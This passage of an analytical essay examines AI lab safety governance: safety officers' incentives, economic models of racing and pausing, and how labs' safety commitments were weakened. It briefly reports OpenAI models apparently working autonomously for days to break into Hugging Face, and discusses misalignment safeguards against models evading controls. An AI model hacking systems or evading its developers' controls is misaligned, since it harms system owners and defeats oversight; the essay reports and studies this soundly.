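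For well-known researchers, d may also be quite small. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, joined Thinking Machines, another AI company. Someone with offers like these doesn't need to fear for their income, and a reputation for having refused a dangerous release might even help them get their next job, though less so at a lab that wants an officer who rarely objects.

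Scarce talent also raises k. Suppose the leaders overrule the officer, the officer resigns, and ten good researchers follow. If each researcher is worth 4 to the lab, the leaders lose 40, which is just enough to make the refusal stand. Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public and internal pressure on labs has worked remarkably well for how little effort has gone into it, both because many people in the companies want to do the right thing and because the companies fear that staff will decide they are working for the villains. But staff don't always use this leverage in favour of caution. OpenAI's staff used it in November 2023 to bring Altman back after the board fired him.

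In the autumn of 2026, staff were asking for a slowdown. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The Irish Times reported that some AI workers were urging executives to pause, and that Altman told an employee meeting OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading the revolt. The petition probably made some difference, but the Hugging Face breach and public pressure were pushing executives in the same direction, so nobody can say how much of the change came from staff.

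Hubinger's reply to Coxon is also good evidence in the companies' favour. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that earlier leavers had given similar warnings, but this time important people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Someone who expected to be fired for saying this probably wouldn't have said it. Still, agreeing on social media that AI is dangerous doesn't delay a product, so d could be near zero for speaking and much higher for refusing a release.

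Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. The experience of Saunders and his colleagues at OpenAI shows that such a belief can be well founded. They won a promise to hold back dangerous models, which the company's first framework might not have included if they had resigned before it was finished. Robinson concluded the opposite about his own position. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported his view that he should have stayed to fight for change, but that the company's speed made this next to impossible.

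Even a completely selfless officer has a reason to give in to pressure. If they refuse to approve a release and lose the job, the lab may replace them with someone who approves everything, so they can expect to refuse only once. It makes sense to save that refusal for the most dangerous model, but the officer doesn't know which model that will be. Later models are usually more capable, so there is nearly always a reason to wait for the next one, and an officer who reasons this way could approve every release in good faith.

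Saunders suggested that anyone in a race should write down the conditions under which they would stop. When they take the job, an officer could write down which test result would make them refuse and give a copy to someone the chief executive doesn't employ.

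## Does one lab's restraint hold if its rivals keep racing?

Suppose the leaders can't overrule the officer, the officer's pay doesn't depend on the launch, and the test results arrive in time. The officer refuses to approve the launch, and the lab waits two months. Its rival, which already has a model on sale, knows the lab can't respond during that time. The rival might spend some of it on its own safety tests, or it might use it to take as many customers as it can. Its choice affects how much the refusal improves safety, and whether the lab would want such an officer.

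### Why a firm might prefer a reckless manager

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s under the name strategic delegation, which means choosing an agent's aims partly for their effect on competitors. John Vickers published an early model in 1985. In Fershtman and Judd's version, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), two owners decide how to pay their managers, who then compete.

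Suppose, for example, that two firms sell the same product. The price starts 30 above the cost of making a unit and falls by 1 for every unit either firm sells. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 10 units at 10 above cost and earns 100. Now suppose one owner pays a bonus on sales, so that the manager acts as if each unit cost 7.5 less to make. The other manager expects this firm to sell more and cuts back to 7.5 units. The firm with the bonus sells 15 units and earns 112.5, while its rival earns about 56. Its owner, who cares only about profit, earns more with a manager who also pursues sales than with one who pursues profit alone.

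The other owner can do the same. When both do, each firm sells 12 units at 6 above cost and earns 72, less than if both had kept ordinary managers. But an owner who went back to plain profit maximisation alone would earn only 64.

A cautious manager lowers a firm's profit in this market unless the rival's manager is cautious too. If one manager treats each unit as costing 6 more than it does and the other maximises profit, the cautious firm's profit falls from 100 to 72 and its rival's rises to 144. If both managers are cautious, each firm earns 112. Customers in an ordinary market would then get fewer goods at a higher price, but if the product were a dangerous AI model, people outside the firms might welcome the smaller supply.

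The result reverses when firms compete by setting prices for products that differ somewhat. If one firm sets a high price, the other can raise its own without losing many customers. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then pay managers to hold sales down, and Sklivas (1987) found the same in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. A cautious manager raises profit if rivals also show restraint, but lowers it if they expand to take the sales the firm gives up. So before appointing a cautious safety officer, a lab would want to know whether its rivals would respond by slowing down or speeding up.

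The rival also has to see the manager's contract. Suppose the first owner arranges the sales bonus secretly, and the other firm sells 10 units as usual. If the first firm then sells 15, the price falls to 5 above cost, and the first firm earns 75 instead of 100. Fershtman and Judd assumed that managers know each other's incentives, reasoning that firms rarely change these contracts and managers would eventually learn their terms.

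Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract rivals can't see can't work as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between owner and manager, and that the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. When those conditions fail, a hidden contract may still have some effect.

Even a visible contract isn't enough if the owner can quietly rewrite it. Once the rival has cut back to 7.5 units, the aggressive firm would earn more by selling 11.25 units (about 127) than by selling 15. A rival that expects this won't cut back as far. The lab therefore faces its time inconsistency problem again, this time with a competitor to convince instead of the public.

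A rival lab can learn from a published framework that an officer has to approve each release. It can't easily find out what the officer is paid or how the lab's leaders responded the last time the officer refused, though it may know more than the public does, because researchers move between labs and talk to each other. If the rival thinks the leaders would overrule the officer under pressure, the appointment gives it little reason to slow down.

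### When the danger is shared

The market example leaves out the risk of a disaster that ruins both firms, which is an important reason for restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with this risk. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to top speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate slower than top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

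Firms that race always develop at top speed. Firms that pace develop slowly enough for safety knowledge to keep up, and if one of them is ahead, it may wait for the other. Let s be the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 - s)(α - β). When the hazard (the rate at which disasters happen) is below that figure, both firms do better racing together than pacing together, so no agreement to pace can last. But if its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up (1 - s)α of its own growth and still suffers the damage from its rival's progress. It therefore keeps racing until the hazard exceeds (1 - s)α, which is the higher of the two thresholds.

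With α = 2, β = 1 and s = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the only equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm wants to change on its own) is racing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and above 1, only pacing is. In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a firm that is slightly ahead would earn about 1.5% less by letting its rival catch up before racing again than by racing throughout, so even a small reward for waiting would change its choice.

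An officer probably makes the most difference when the danger is in the middle range. When the danger is low, an officer who holds the lab back mostly helps the rival take the market. When it is very high, self-interested leaders have reason to slow down without being told to. In between, a rival that is sure the officer can hold the lab back has a reason to slow down as well. Nobody has measured which range AI is in. The rival's leaders may also see less danger than the officer does, and could therefore keep racing even though slowing down would be better for them.

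The model gives some support to pausing alone, because the rival then decides by itself how far to go beyond the safe level, and it too would lose everything in a disaster. But Fudenberg and Koh found that even when the hazard is high, a firm that starts far enough beyond the safe level may keep racing because safety knowledge would take too long to catch up. A lab that appoints a strict officer late in the race may therefore get less cooperation from its rivals than if it had appointed one earlier.

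Faster safety research helps. If safety knowledge advanced at 0.8 of top speed instead of 0.5, and the hazard didn't depend on how far ahead the firms were, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.9 would then rule out racing. In this model, safety knowledge advances by itself, but in reality somebody has to pay for it.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also studied firms that see each other's models only at deployment, some time after development. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, racing is an equilibrium whatever the delay, but pacing is one only if the delay is short enough. With a discount rate of 3, the other numbers from the first example and a constant hazard, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 periods at a hazard of 0.6, and 0.61 periods at a hazard of 0.9. The length of a period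 is arbitrary, but the maximum delay is about seven times as long in the more dangerous case.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside assessors working inside a lab could shorten the delay by revealing the lab's progress before deployment. An internal officer could announce the same facts, but rivals would have less reason to believe someone the lab pays.

### How much one lab can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs to examine what changes when one or all of them slow down. It uses the same scenario as Gan's work on risk ceilings, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions that the model doesn't test.

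Each of the three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the prospects of all three. Each lab considers only its own third of the danger its speed creates. The table shows the results for several cases, with the share spent on safety research held at 5%.

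| Who slows down | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at every lab | 75% |
| One lab, partly | 10% at that lab, 46% at its rivals | 68% |
| One lab, almost completely | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| All labs, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% at every lab | 47% |
| All labs, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% at every lab | 6% |

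Under the last rule, the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. If only one lab slows down that much, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it applied to every lab. A rule that delays every lab by one year reduces risk more than one lab almost stopping its research.

A fall from 75% to 57% would still be an enormous benefit to everyone else, if the assumptions were right, but the lab that slows down would be worse off. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting the lower risk of catastrophe. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. A lab whose leaders care only about their own payoff therefore wouldn't appoint an officer who would stop nearly all research while rivals continued.

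They might accept a less drastic officer. By the same formulas, a lab that cuts its research share to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7 percentage points and gives up almost none of its expected payoff, because the lower risk nearly makes up for its smaller chance of the prize. The payoff leaves out revenue from customers along the way, so the result could be quite different for a real lab.

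In the table, rivals slow down in response to one lab's restraint, but this depends on the size of the prize relative to what a lab keeps if it loses. With a smaller prize, Gan found that rivals speed up in response to a little restraint. The main case is exactly on the boundary between these two responses, so a very small slowdown by one lab initially has no effect on the other two. The model therefore can't show whether real rivals would match a lab's restraint or take advantage of it.

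Under the common rule with no limit on the delay, each lab's expected payoff would be more than three times what it gets from racing. But Gan found that labs wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to follow the rule, because each would gain by speeding up once the others had slowed. The voluntary accord that several labs signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in the model the race is as fast as before.

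Gan calculated how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. On a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe is 1.39, racing labs require a reduction of at least 0.083 per month of delay, while labs acting together require 0.0025. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. But Gan set the strength of that competition to make racing labs spend exactly 50% on capability research, so the result isn't independent evidence that competition is the main reason labs move fast.

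The results also depend heavily on the assumed level of danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers that chance to about 4%. Gan attributes the gap between racing and the common rule to two causes, the contest and the labs' neglect of the danger they impose on each other. When Gan averages over the two orders in which these causes could be removed, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap in the 25% case. For a reader who thinks even 25% is far too high, all of these figures serve only to illustrate the mechanism.

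### How people respond to a rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people react when a competitor takes risks. They recruited participants online and paired each with a rival, with both playing companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

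The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, much more than anyone could earn in a single round. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

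Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the findings.

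The clearest pattern was that participants copied their rivals. In the fullest versions of the analysis, when a participant had just played safe and the two players were level, the odds of the participant choosing unsafe development were 84% to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen it. Restraint therefore seems to encourage restraint, which makes safety choices look more like firms' prices, which rivals tend to match, than their output, which rivals tend to offset. The same pattern suggests that a careless rival would make a careful lab more likely to abandon its restraint.

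The evidence that falling behind made people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among participants who had just played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just taken a risk, the estimates suggest that those further behind were slightly less likely to choose unsafe development again.

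Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depended on everything that had happened before, so the copying may not be purely a reaction to the rival's last move. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would play without one. A failure hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a catastrophe that hurts everyone. Participants played online for a small prize, with no board, staff or safety officer to object. The results make it plausible that a rival's conduct can matter more than the stated risk, but a lab can't use them to predict how long its competitor would wait.

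### Promises that depend on rivals

If rivals tend to copy each other, a lab could promise to hold back for as long as they do. Such a promise is a conditional commitment, which binds only while rivals do the same or while the lab is in a stated position. In the worked example, shipping was worth g = 30 with the rival behind and g = 100 with the rival ahead. Suppose a lab loses the difference of 70 if it pauses while its rival ships, and both labs face the same choice. With h still at 40 and no promises, the lab's payoffs are as follows.

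| | Rival pauses | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 0 | -70 |
| Lab ships | -10 | -10 |

Each lab does best by matching the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. Both would rather pause together, but each will pause only if it is at least six-sevenths sure the other will too. If both ship, each lab is only 10 worse off than if both had paused, while people outside the labs would lose 400 if each release harmed them by 200.

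A lab's promise to pause unless a rival is ahead can help rivals predict its behavior, even though the promise looked worthless earlier because it only described what the lab would do anyway. If both labs make the promise and can quickly see each other's releases, neither has to risk losing 70 to find out whether the other is serious.

Such a promise is also easier to keep. Suppose shipping while the rival pauses is worth 55 instead of 30. Without a promise, the lab would gain 15 by shipping. With the promise, the reputational loss of R = 20 is enough to stop it, because 55 - 40 - 20 = -5. The conditional promise doesn't apply when the rival is ahead, whereas an unconditional promise would need an additional penalty of 40 to hold in that case.

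Fudenberg and Koh found that this kind of promise can work without outside enforcement. Each firm paces as long as both have paced, and races forever once either has departed from the plan. If the hazard is low enough that racing remains a believable threat, the arrangement works exactly when both firms do better pacing together than racing together. For this to work, both firms have to see a departure soon after it happens.

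A safety officer's instructions could include the condition, like the fixed orders given to Schelling's agent. The economics paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that when a game is played only once, players who act through such agents can reach many outcomes that they couldn't reach directly. In the market example, each owner could tell its manager to sell 7.5 units if the other manager has the same orders, and 10 otherwise. Each firm would then earn 112.5 instead of 72. This arrangement would be a cartel, and labs that agree to slow down together may have to show competition authorities that their agreement is not one.

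Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modeled conditional promises with penalties in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers can each promise to work safely, and the promise counts only if both make it. A developer that declines can take risks without punishment. If a developer promises and then cuts corners, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

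In a model by Han and colleagues, when unsafe work goes one and a half times as fast as safe work, developers' private interests conflict with the common interest if the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, combining voluntary promises with penalties improved safety more than penalties alone. At lower risks, developers could still take chances that were worth taking. But these benefits depend on someone being able to punish a broken promise, and labs have no agreed way to slow down a rival that breaks one.

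Having more rivals also makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a lab has five rivals, each 90% likely to hold back, and any one of them could do the full damage of 70 by shipping. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five hold back is only 59%. To be six-sevenths sure that all five will, the lab would need each to be about 97% reliable. A promise to hold back only if rivals do is therefore only about as strong as the least cautious lab it covers.

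When labs' promises of restraint depend on what their rivals do, one lab's release can free all the others from their promises. Suppose three labs have each promised to hold back a dangerous model unless a competitor releases something comparable. The first decides that its model falls just below the threshold for a dangerous model and ships it. The second decides that the two models are comparable and ships its own, and the third now has two reasons to follow. Once it does, all three dangerous models are on sale, though no lab has clearly broken its promise. The same could happen if no lab had shipped but one believed a false rumour about a rival's secret training run.

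So it matters who decides whether the condition has been met. If the lab's officer can block a release but the chief executive decides what counts as a comparable rival model, the chief executive can get around the officer by calling a rival's model comparable. Letting the officer decide would help, but the officer knows much less about the rival's model than about their own lab's, so two honest officers at competing labs could each conclude that the other lab had moved first.

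A conditional promise can also weaken while everyone is keeping it. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) looks at two countries that pause AI development together and watch each other for secret progress. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could reach the paused frontier in less and less time. In the main example, this takes 12 months at the start of the pause but under 6 months two years later. As that time shrinks, each country is left with too little time to respond to cheating, and cooperation stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

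Labs can't inspect or retaliate the way governments can, and these dates depend on assumptions about one imaginary rivalry. But labs that keep buying chips during a pause would face a similar problem. A promise to pause together would be easier to sustain if it had a review date and included checks on both computing power and releases.

The labs could also narrow the release from the promise. If a rival ships a model with dangerous hacking abilities, a lab has reason to reconsider its limits on hacking, but not its limits on biological weapons. The condition could allow a lab only to match what the rival has done, and only after a notice period in which the officer checks the evidence. The lab would risk some loss while it waited, so its leaders would accept this only if the period was short or the loss was small.

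The simple version of the promise also gives the labs no way to restart the pause. Once every lab has shipped, each can say that the condition for pausing no longer holds, and whichever lab stops first loses 70. A better version would say when the pause starts again, for example once the labs have adequate safeguards for the released models or reach the next danger threshold. All the labs would have to stop at the same time, so they would need to agree on the restart point before the first lab broke away.

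## Which commitments were weakened as competition grew?

Since 2023, labs have often had to decide whether to keep a safety commitment while a rival was gaining on them. Some rewrote the commitment, while others kept the wording but did less than it promised or interpreted it more narrowly than outsiders did. Competition is the obvious explanation, but a lab may also have learned something new, found the commitment too expensive, or reorganised its staff for unrelated reasons.

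### The computing power OpenAI promised its alignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the next four years.

In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. The magazine's unnamed sources said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, in the same week that Sutskever left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety culture had taken second place to shiny products. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* recalled the remark about shiny products when OpenAI reorganised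 its safety staff again in 2026.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total. But chips were scarce in early 2024, and any that the team used were unavailable for products.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how it would spread the promised 20% of its computing power over the four years, so it could have argued that most of it wasn't due yet. That argument became hard to make when it dissolved the Superalignment team after ten months, even though it said it was moving the work into its wider research. Outsiders can check a promise like this only if the lab publishes records of how it uses its computing power.

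Cost seems the best explanation. Google and Anthropic both released strong models during those ten months, which probably made chips harder to spare, but no public evidence connects a refused request to a rival's launch. Leike led the research without controlling the budget, so he could protest or leave but couldn't enforce the pledge. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, which mentions no fixed share.

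### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, had an escape clause about other developers. The clause was very narrow, and Anthropic widened it a year later, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in the third version of its framework.

| Framework | What triggers the clause | What the lab may or must do |
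|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must then press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | May lower its safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it discloses the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer |
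| Google DeepMind, third version | No specific event | May justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or all competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures | Must delay its most capable models until it has a strong safety case or matches those competitors |

OpenAI's stated reason in the framework is that if another developer releases a dangerous system without safeguards, the risk to the world rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, writing that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. That condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in one step, but it wouldn't stop several labs with similar clauses from gradually lowering theirs together.

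The clause was part of a larger revision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a set of targeted improvements based on the company's own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field. Some of the changes had little to do with rivals. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk because it thought the problem needed solutions across society and didn't meet its new definition of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and noticed that OpenAI had also dropped a dedicated effort to find kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet.

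Competition was affecting the pace of testing. OpenAI wrote in its updated risk framework that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety leader at OpenAI, responded that automation had let the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests can be faster without being worse, but Heidecke was defending a process he helped run.

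### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy matched each level of model capability with a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

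Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and contains no such pledge. Anthropic now keeps two lists of safeguards. The first contains what it will do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to these safeguards alone. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now on the second list.

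In return, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and its riskier internal ones, and explains why Anthropic went ahead with them. Anthropic also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

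Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too when it announced the new version. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had acted slowly, and the think tank RAND had judged the highest level of security impossible at present.

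Anthropic made the change before its models reached the higher thresholds, which makes it easier to see as an honest revision. But its reasons were mostly about how hard the promise would be to keep and what rivals would do in the meantime. It didn't claim that its models had turned out to be less dangerous.

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation in its statements to the press, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

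Anthropic was gaining ground on OpenAI when it dropped the pledge. Its annual revenue reportedly grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, while OpenAI's grew from $24 billion to about $40 billion by August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Anthropic was therefore probably more worried about having to pause alone in the future than about losing customers at the time.

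In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who followed the policy closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some thought that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything after that. Williams and Freund are less critical, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. But they fault the company for letting people believe the promise was binding. They also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to those risks in a report would cause less outcry than breaking a pledge.

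Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deployed its most capable models. On balance, though, they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow.

The worked example gives their view some support. With a pledge to pause, the leaders gain 20 more by shipping if the officer withholds the evidence, because nobody sees that they broke a promise. Without the pledge, they gain 60 either way, so they have no reason to pressure the officer. Anthropic similarly said that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The officer's report is now more likely to be frank but less likely to stop a release.

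The new policy also favours continuing when the evidence is unclear, whereas the 2024 text favoured waiting. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival was careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier can contain the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

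Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant decisions about models, but the job is now harder. An officer who wanted to refuse approval could once point to a written promise to pause, but now has to rely mainly on the company's own assessment of the risk. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy. If Anthropic followed that procedure for version 3.0, the officer helped propose the change, though outsiders couldn't tell from this how willingly.

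Anthropic has since strengthened its commitments slightly. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic used to share the final, unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and it now promises to share them with at least 200 employees.

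The company has also rewritten its threshold for automated AI research three times since February, counting version 3.0. In July it decided that a model wouldn't cross the threshold if overall AI progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that such a trend might continue rather than speed up. That may well be correct, but a safety officer can't do much with a threshold whose definition changes every few months.

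### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released a competing model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. Safety experts claimed that the company had left out safeguards against misalignment, which are protections in case a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework required these only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said the model hadn't shown. Nolan (2026) described both sides of the dispute for Fortune in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*.

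The framework allows both readings, but the critics' is more natural. The rule is in a table with one column for the danger and another for the safeguards. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment before any large-scale internal use of a High cyber model, and sets no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" are in the danger column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to evade controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk.

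OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a lab gains little by guarding against something a model can't do. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments a lab can use to show that its safeguards are adequate. This suggests that the rule did apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI could have met it by documenting that the model couldn't act alone. Nolan doesn't report the view of the Safety Advisory Group, which judges safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether it agreed with the company.

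The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models reportedly worked on their own for days to break into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. He and other experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, where the framework calls for a halt in development.

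Johnson conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One test for the Critical threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack might not have been serious enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident.

### A late report and some unexplained edits

Google's best-known lapse was publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it opened the model to the public in late March 2025. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety, and in 2023 Google and other companies had promised the White House to publish reports on these for significant new models. Google called the March release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its international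 safety pledges.

A three-week delay is small, but competition would be expected to cause it, because customers care about a model's release date and few care when its safety report appears. Google never said it had hurried because of a rival. Its safety councils may have approved the timing, objected to it or never discussed it.

Google DeepMind also loosened its framework that year. Stelling and colleagues compared the second and third versions and found that several thresholds had become vaguer. The company had given twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, but replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of the councils that would review safety cases with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders know even less about who could refuse a release.

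xAI made similar edits between February and August 2025. It had promised to let outside specialists test its safeguards, but in the new version it said only that it might show such specialists unredacted copies of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, and changed this to "may notify".

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, and they point out that a company can make its public text vaguer while improving what it does internally. Without a stated reason, outsiders have no good way to tell whether that has happened. Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations of its 2026 revision.

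### Teams that closed or moved

According to Adnkronos, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024, its AGI Readiness team a few months later, and its Mission Alignment unit early in 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded a fourth team, Preparedness, in July, but OpenAI denies this. The Next Web, which had repeated the claim, later admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

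OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team and described the change as "streamlining" before its stock market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, so the cuts weren't aimed only at safety.

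A reorganisation breaks a commitment only if the lab had promised something about the team. OpenAI's 20% compute commitment to Superalignment effectively ended with that team. The 2025 framework gives duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and a board committee, but it doesn't promise a separate Preparedness team, so OpenAI could have disbanded that team without breaking the framework. Someone was still doing the assessment work in August, when OpenAI assessed Astra as possibly Critical.

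The effect of staff departures on a commitment is harder to judge. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety staff OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026, had been working with other companies on a commitment to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In November, OpenAI wrote that it checks, during training and again before deployment, how easily it can monitor its models. This suggests it hasn't abandoned the aim, but doesn't show how the work with other companies is going.

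### Promises that labs kept or strengthened

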